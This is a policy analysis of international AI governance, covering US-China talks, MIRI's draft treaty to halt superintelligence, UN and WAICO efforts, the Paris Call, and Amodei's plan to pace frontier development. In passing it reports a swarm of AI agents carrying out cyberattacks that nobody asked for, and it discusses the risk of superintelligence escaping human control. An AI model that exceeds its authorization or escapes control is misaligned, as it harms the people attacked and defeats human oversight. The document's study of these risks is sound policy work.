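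The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because armies already use AI for many decisions unrelated to nuclear weapons. But according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the official Chinese account does not mention the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work.

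| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Agreed | Agreed | Written by both |
| Regular dialogue (September 2026) | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November | Written by both |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | Written by both |
| Guardrails (November 2026) | Trump: agreed that some are necessary | Xi called for coordination on risks | Spoken by Trump only |
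| Humans in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Bessent: agreed | Not mentioned | Spoken by Bessent only |

The two governments have therefore committed in writing to talk, to set up a way of reporting incidents, and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Neither has accepted any limit on the AI it may build. The American claims about Shenzhen may be accurate, since leaders often agree on more than their officials publish. But China could later deny an agreement it never wrote down, and the United States could interpret the agreement as it liked.

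### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft, published in November 2025, is one of the most detailed designs for a regime led by the two powers. The regime is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do so safely. They think learning this could take decades. They expect that superintelligence built with current methods could escape human control and cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

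An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they want as many countries as possible to join the agreement. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections.

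The main rule limits how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is below what some existing models used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

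To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. As a rough estimate, suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed. Sixteen chips would then reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Under the draft's assumptions, a single unmonitored cluster could therefore do little harm. But sixteen such clusters could reach the upper limit in three months if their owner could make them work together efficiently.

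Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections at short notice. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether companies were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking. The United States and China could each also verify compliance by their own means, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

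A limit on computation does not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI algorithms, along with research that would undermine the monitoring. Inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can't detect ideas by looking for physical space or electricity use.

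States that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally measures to disrupt any project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe that the two powers, if they were worried enough, could persuade or suppress every other potential developer. The superpowers treated potential nuclear states in a similar way, but the nonproliferation treaty let them keep their own weapons. The MIRI draft would require its sponsors to stop the work they were trying to prevent elsewhere. Other states would therefore have less reason to complain of a double standard, but the sponsors would find the terms much harder to accept.

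Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, risk leaking secrets through inspections, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

### How such a regime could end, or never begin

A government is more likely to accept a halt if it knows how the halt will end. Finke looked for precedents in arms and environmental treaties, including those on nonproliferation, biological weapons and ozone. None of them states the conditions under which its purpose would be fully met and the treaty would lapse. Their terms for ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

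Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training computation like MIRI's, and looks for a test to decide when members should raise it. Finke's most important criterion is that the test accurately measure whether AI has become safer, even when companies are spending heavily to pass it. The test should also leave states some freedom to change their minds, give a clear result, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. An expiry date, for example, is clear but doesn't measure safety, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race as soon as the limit ended. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

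Finke recommends that the limit hold for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice, one month more than the nonproliferation treaty requires. Finke bases the four months on how fast an outsider might catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

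Four months leaves little time to save an agreement, and members might be tempted to leave. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members can switch off each other's chips remotely, as some researchers have proposed. Concern for reputation did not save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

The option of a halt may not last either. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the MIRI draft, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these concern new methods that need less computation. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that operate autonomously. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its parameters fit in about a terabyte,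 so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today exceeds MIRI's upper limit by a factor of a hundred. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after a little over four years at the slow rate, or after less than fourteen months at the fast rate. The range is too wide to predict how long the limit would work without the ban on research, but at either rate the two powers would have to keep lowering it.

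Barnett considers states' refusal to accept inspections reversible, since a new government or a frightening accident could change their minds. The worst outcome is therefore that the United States and China trust each other enough for a treaty only after the chips or the dangerous models have spread too far. To keep a treaty possible, governments could begin tracking chips now without agreeing to stop anything. Barnett expects such steps to cost relatively little.

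### Suspicion in both capitals

The most common objection to a joint regime is that the two states distrust each other too much. Each also tends to see the other as the main source of danger, as the Geneva talks showed. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the 2026 talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. They were partly right, since the United States announced new restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as a test of the truce between the two countries.

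Some former American officials reply that AI safety talks are useful even without trust because, as they told Chow, the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The argument is sensible for Americans, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to disclose less.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes separating the rivalry from the shared dangers. In *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, he counts chips, models and export controls as rivalry, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared dangers. The two governments could then work together on the dangers while still competing. Bessent made much the same distinction in his speech. This separation works for warnings about accidents, but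 less well for a treaty like MIRI's, which would control the chips and models themselves.

The MIRI draft addresses distrust through verification, which could reassure a government that fears the other will cheat but offers less to one that thinks the whole agreement is meant to hold it back. A halt would also affect the two sides differently. The United States would give up its lead, because the same limit would apply to companies in both countries. China would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors and accept tracking of its chips, just when its companies were trying to become independent of American suppliers. The Cold War superpowers were also reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states that cannot trust the monitoring devices could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. This would reveal fewer secrets,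 but the states would lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

President Trump's position may be a greater obstacle than Chinese suspicion. The Straits Times reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A state that expects to win the AI race has little reason to stop it unless it also fears the technology it would produce.

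### A duopoly, or only a symbol

Other countries object that two governments would be writing rules for everyone. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being giant cloud-computing companies. India made a similar complaint about the nonproliferation treaty and never joined it.

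China has partly adopted this objection. Asked in September whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, and described the bilateral talks as useful alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China gives up little by taking this position, which appeals to the developing countries whose support it wants. But the position also makes it awkward for China to present a finished treaty with the United States, as the Soviet Union did in 1967. Zhou Bo, another Tsinghua researcher quoted by China Daily, sees less of a conflict. Zhou thinks the two leading AI states have a responsibility to discuss common rules, and that their progress could be an example for others.

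Scher and colleagues reply that the council can grow, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few states have to approve each change. Their draft also depends on states outside the council more than its structure suggests. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they use, and a company in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The two powers would need help from all three countries to track new chips, and the three governments could ask for something in return, perhaps including seats on the council.

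Sceptics of the present talks worry more about an agreement that changes nothing than about a duopoly. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. Starting small has a precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on the Partial Test Ban less than two months later, though the hotline did not cause the ban, which they had been discussing for years.

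A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Sun and Zhou both want the governments to agree in advance which incidents require contact, and Sun also wants each to name the departments responsible. Those rules would make a failure to respond harder to excuse, but they would also require each government to decide whether it would tell its main rival that one of its own companies had lost control of a model.

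## AI governance without the United States

The United States has recently been more willing to discuss AI with China than to join wider efforts to govern AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and in 2024 it led a UN resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Its policy changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### American policy since 2025

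In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration, though China signed it. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration complained that international bodies often favoured "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese influence. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called worry about existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that no other country took this position. The administration would rather have other countries adopt American AI, so that American products set the standards without a treaty.

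The United States has still signed some texts. In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. Another 84 countries and two international organisations also endorsed it, but it had no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement came out of a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

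American officials also keep attending meetings whose results they don't sign. The White House sent an adviser to the UN talks in Geneva in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions behind the Paris Call that November. In between, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

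None of these texts was binding, so legal force does not explain which ones the United States signs. It has signed statements about growth and adoption, and refused those that might give foreigners a say over American companies. The administration does accept some control of AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models and kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, then lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes the episode as a reminder of how far other countries depend on American decisions.

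### The efforts that went ahead

| Effort | Who takes part | Legal force | Limits on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | None |
| UN dialogue | 163 countries at the first session | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | European and some other states | Binds states that ratify | Indirect, and each state decides how |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 states | A treaty sets up the body | None |
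| Paris Call | Nine states, nine companies | None | Voluntary promises on testing and shutdown |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Not yet written | Not yet known |
| Guterres's framework | All UN members, if they agree | Not yet written | Not yet known |

The UN panel, which has a three-year mandate, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. The report found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

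Governments discussed the report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue excludes military AI and produces a summary by its chairs rather than a negotiated text. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

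Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that the dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that its value lies in making other countries' rules compatible. Those countries could agree on common terms, comparable risk categories and a shared format for reporting incidents. Such agreements would be useful, but they would not stop anyone from building a model.

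There is also little money. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, recalls that governments at the UN's 2024 summit had no appetite for anything ambitious "and even less money" (*Architecture Without an Architect?*, 2026).

The Council of Europe convention is the only text in the table that binds states on how they use and regulate AI. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, so the United States cannot block it. But each state may choose how to deal with private companies, and the convention exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. A frontier developer could therefore train a dangerous model without breaching the convention.

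The Paris Call, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, comes closest to addressing the developers. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six states and ten companies as the first signatories. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the United States did not. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

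The companies promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than most rules, which apply only once a product is on sale. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For an American company, those authorities are mainly American. An executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary scheme for developers to let the US government see certain models up to 30 days before release, but it rules out mandatory licensing, so the promise to comply with national standards means little in the United States for now.

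In September 2026, Finland and Norway led an appeal by the leaders of more than twenty countries for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). None of the leading American or Chinese developers is based in Finland or Norway.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office called the plan the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so the compact could reach all the leading developers, but either government could block it or weaken it until it resembled the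 New Delhi declaration. Britain could also pass its own law, which would apply to Google DeepMind's London operations.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments in July that common ways to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility would let safeguards apply wherever the technology is used (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). On 23 November he asked them to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight (Al Jazeera). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea.

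### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any member of the European Union.

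A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. The organisation's priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. The agreement refers to safe development, but none of these tasks would restrict what developers build, including those in China, the only member country with developers close to the frontier.

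Of Young's three forms of leadership, China has been strongest in the entrepreneurial form. It turned a speech into a signed treaty within a year and brought Guterres to the ceremony. However, experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the organisation more of an optics exercise, with few high-level signatories and few African ones. The complaint about African signatories is hard to accept, because ten of the 29 founders were African and three more African states have joined since. The complaint about rank has more force, although several deputy prime ministers signed. Recruiting countries is also easier when membership requires almost nothing of them.

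China has shown intellectual leadership in AI governance, but only on a narrow set of issues. It mainly argues that unequal access to AI is the most urgent problem and that rich countries should not write the rules alone. Many governments agree. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China also had a large audience that others had neglected. As Chesterman notes, the UN estimated in 2024 that about a hundred states belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives. But WAICO has not proposed a way to limit dangerous models, and Chinese law has borrowed its risk categories from international safety reports written by researchers in many countries.

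Structural leadership requires rewards or threats, but countries can get China's most attractive product, cheap open-weight models, whether or not they join WAICO. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as affordability and access, which suits Chinese companies. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also credited China with progress on capacity-building in Southeast Asia. The ozone treaty's founders could withhold trade and money from outsiders. China would gain similar leverage if it gave only members its best models or subsidised computing power, but it would then look more like the exclusive club it criticises. Some Chinese companies have begun to release their models more cautiously.

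### What outsiders can bargain with

Market access already gives the EU leverage over American AI companies. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The act is a law rather than an international regime, but it constrains American companies without US consent, which none of the bodies in the table can do.

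The EU's AI Act does not ban anyone from training a model, and it mostly does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The EU has also been loosening its rules. In 2026 it postponed the act's obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by 16 months.

Suppose an American developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it in the EU. If a new EU safety rule would delay its best model everywhere and cost it 30, it would do better to leave the EU market. If Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea adopted the same rule, and the company earned 35 across the EU and those four countries, it would do better to comply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that middle powers should cooperate, since none can match the United States or China alone but together they can keep some control over their technology.

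In this example, the coalition cannot impose a rule that costs the company more than 35. It could require testing and incident reports, but not a halt to frontier development, which would cost far more. The members must also be willing to carry out the threat. If losing the model would badly harm their own economies, the company may expect them to give in, particularly if the American government threatens tariffs in return.

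Chip-making equipment offers more leverage but is riskier to use. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every maker of the most advanced chips needs. The interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses how a group of middle powers could build their own frontier model. It predicts that the United States would resist with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, or a block on exports of Nvidia chips, and suggests that the group threaten to slow or divert supplies such as ASML's. The same threat could in principle support a safety rule. But existing chip factories already have their machines, so a cut-off would slow growth in computing power without stopping current training. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, joined Pax Silica in June 2026, so it does not seem to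 be preparing for such a confrontation.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers offer sites for secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. AI companies would gain too, because they would depend less on the American government. Forethought also recommends that middle powers use AI widely, since a company loses more by cutting off a large customer. These deals would mostly secure access to AI rather than restrain it. A host government could make inspection a condition, but it would be competing with hosts that didn't. The June order is another reason for caution, because a data centre in France is of little help if Washington can tell the company to switch off foreign access.

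Other governments may side with one superpower. Chatham House considers this the most rational choice for some states, especially those facing acute security threats or with little technical capacity. They get advanced technology quickly, but they may have to accept the superpower's standards and have few options if its priorities change.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of this leverage depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than cheap or freely available ones.

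| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge computing power brings large gains, and the leaders protect their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, which gives it the means and a motive to restrict access, and security agencies press it to do so. The article treats the June 2026 restrictions as the start of such a regime. It advises some countries to hold a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Such positions are valuable in almost every scenario, especially those in which AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

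In these scenarios, other countries have the most leverage over American AI companies when limits on those companies would do little for safety. If the gap between American models and cheap alternatives is small, a country can switch to an alternative, so its threat to close its market is credible. But many developers can then build nearly the same thing, and limiting only the American ones would achieve little. If the gap is large, limiting a few American companies would achieve a great deal, but losing their products would hurt other countries most. Supply-chain leverage avoids this problem when the gap depends on computing power, because the leaders then need more chips.

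### A text for later, or two camps

Supporters can argue that these efforts prepare rules for the United States to join once its policy changes. Chesterman thinks major change in international institutions requires a crisis, such as the First World War, which led to the League of Nations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also suggests that only a crisis may make rapid progress politically possible. Governments in a crisis have little time to draft rules, so a tested text would help. In the ozone regime, the Vienna Convention prepared for the Montreal Protocol in roughly this way, but the United States helped write both.

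The record is worse for regimes that the United States stayed out of. It has still not ratified the comprehensive test ban, which has been open to ratification for thirty years. Other states rewrote the rules on seabed mining largely to meet American objections, but the United States still did not join. The landmine ban protected its members even though the major powers stayed away, but a country that restrains its own AI companies gets little protection from a dangerous model built in the United States.

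The drafting is also less advanced than this argument needs. Among the existing texts, only the Paris Call covers in much detail how developers should control their models, and it sets no common limit on risk. Work on such a limit could continue at the AI summits, which have hosts arranged through 2028. But Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the summits still rely on an ad hoc secretariat and each host's preferred agenda. They recommend a more durable secretariat and a separate track for frontier AI.

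Critics reply that parallel bodies will become rival camps. Several experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together encourage governments to think in terms of two blocs. If so, a later American government might reject a text simply because it came from the other bloc, as American opponents of a UN role did with internet naming.

For now, some governments have joined more than one of these groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and three weeks later became a founding member of WAICO. Britain belongs to Pax Silica and signed the Paris Call. Governments can do this because none of these groups demands much of its members or punishes them for joining another. Pax Silica also has little to offer so far. Its first funding call offers three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, and many of its members mainly want assurance that they will keep access to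 American models.

Technical standards could divide countries more deeply than declarations do. The same experts thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Companies would then build products for one set of standards or the other, and a country that had bought thousands of those products would find it expensive to switch, regardless of which declarations it had signed.

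## Whether an AI regime could work without China

If technical standards divided the world into two camps, the American camp would start with the strongest models, most of the computing power and nearly every company needed to make advanced chips. Some American executives and Western scholars think its members could found an AI regime by themselves and deal with China later. Whether they could do so depends on the regime's purpose.

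China's absence would weaken common safety standards least. If the United States, Europe and Japan required developers to test their models and report accidents, people there would be safer from those developers' mistakes whatever China did. Members could also apply the rules to Chinese companies that sell in their markets, as the EU's AI Act does.

A slower pace of development is harder to sustain, because American governments would probably accept it only while American companies were ahead.

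The most ambitious aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and one capable outsider is enough to defeat a regime with that aim. If China did not agree to hold back, the members would have to prevent it from building such a system, mainly by denying it chips.

### Designs for a club of allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops in more detail ideas similar to those in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace".

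An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants. Belfield thinks including China could stop states from undercutting each other on safety. But he expects general antagonism, Chinese anger at existing chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage to keep China out, so an agency of American allies is more likely.

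A "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield calls an NPT for AI, would give states a reason to obey the agency. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies might be enough to build the registry. Auditors would then check at random for missing chips. Future chips might confirm their location by how long they took to answer a signal, or stop working without regular approval. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

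Chips suit this purpose because new generations quickly make old ones obsolete, so a state cannot simply stockpile them. Also, few companies can make them. Belfield notes that each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

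Belfield's allied partnership would go further and pool money for the largest training runs. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get tiered access based on their contributions. That programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield ranks the partnership above private or purely national projects for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility.

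The comparison with the NPT leaves out that the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, co-sponsored the treaty. Washington could threaten its client states because it trusted Moscow not to take them in. A Secure Chips Agreement without China would have no such partner, so a state that the agency rejected could turn to China, first for models and later perhaps for chips. The design also relies on progress continuing to depend on ever larger training runs. Belfield accepts that the agreement would be much less attractive if better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

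The existing group closest to an AI regime without China is Pax Silica. Ten of its partners signed a declaration in November 2026. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* calls it the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Russian outlet Sputnik, citing the State Department, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to protect the goods, software and knowledge in the AI supply chain, along with ports, communications and energy supplies. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

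The declaration is about secure supplies, whereas Belfield's members would first have to regulate their own frontier AI. The list also omits Taiwan and the Netherlands, and the members could not control the supply of advanced chips without them.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to both restrict China and cooperate with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

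The September essay proposes that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also proposes that Washington not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

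In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the domestic part into an outline for legislation. Its most concrete limit would make a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

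The plan's restrictions on China and its waiting period for American companies depend on each other, because the further behind China is, the longer those companies can wait without being overtaken. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions, since it competes with Chinese models. But the waiting period would bind Anthropic too, and the company has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

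### How much time the lead provides

Finke assumed that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If American progress stopped completely during a wait while Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut that lead by two or three months, which is less than half. A one-year halt would erase the lead and put China five months ahead.

A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. A model seven months behind is therefore roughly two doublings behind and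 would manage tasks of about seven hours. In the table, American models stay at 27 hours during the delay.

| American delay | Who leads afterwards | Length of task Chinese models can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | United States, by 7 months | 7 hours |
| 60 days | United States, by 5 months | 10 hours |
| 90 days | United States, by 4 months | 12 hours |
| One year | China, by 5 months | 71 hours |

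The hours are only an illustration, because the seven-month gap comes from different tests. The result also depends on the size of the lead, which has varied a good deal. A 90-day wait would use up about three quarters of a four-month lead, but if the lead were fourteen months, even a one-year halt would leave the United States two months ahead.

Amodei's waiting period would apply again to each significantly better model. If each wait shortened the American lead by a full 90 days and American companies regained none of it in between, the third wait would end a seven-month lead. In practice each wait would shorten the lead by less, because companies could continue research with older models. Modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that waits of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by only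 about two months, which is the middle of a wide range of outcomes.

Chinese companies might also slow down as they caught up. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that these companies make up for their lack of computing power partly through distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one. A company that relies on distillation has less to learn once nobody is ahead of it. But if it stole the American model itself, it would catch up at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, therefore wants American companies to use some of the time they gain to improve security.

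Parrack is less worried about the lead in months because he thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. By his estimate, the leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, the American company could regain three lost months in a little over three months. If China put half its computing power into research and an American project matched that amount, the United States would still have 17 times as much as China left for running AI (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is 1).

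This is partly a forecast about what happens once AI does more of the research. If one company were already working nearly twice as fast as its rival, its lead would be growing steadily, but the measured gap has remained a matter of months. Distillation may have offset much of the advantage so far.

Lifland objects that the American lead is too short even if nothing goes wrong. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and no estimate of the lead allows that much time. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, a regime without China can only provide time to reach an agreement with it.

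### Chip controls and open-weight models

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later added controls on chip-making equipment. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Congress that the controls had already affected China's ability to make more advanced AI chips (Clark 2025). Anthropic supports the controls, but other evidence supports his claim. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, testified in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Chinese companies have added factories since then, so the figure is probably too low for 2026.

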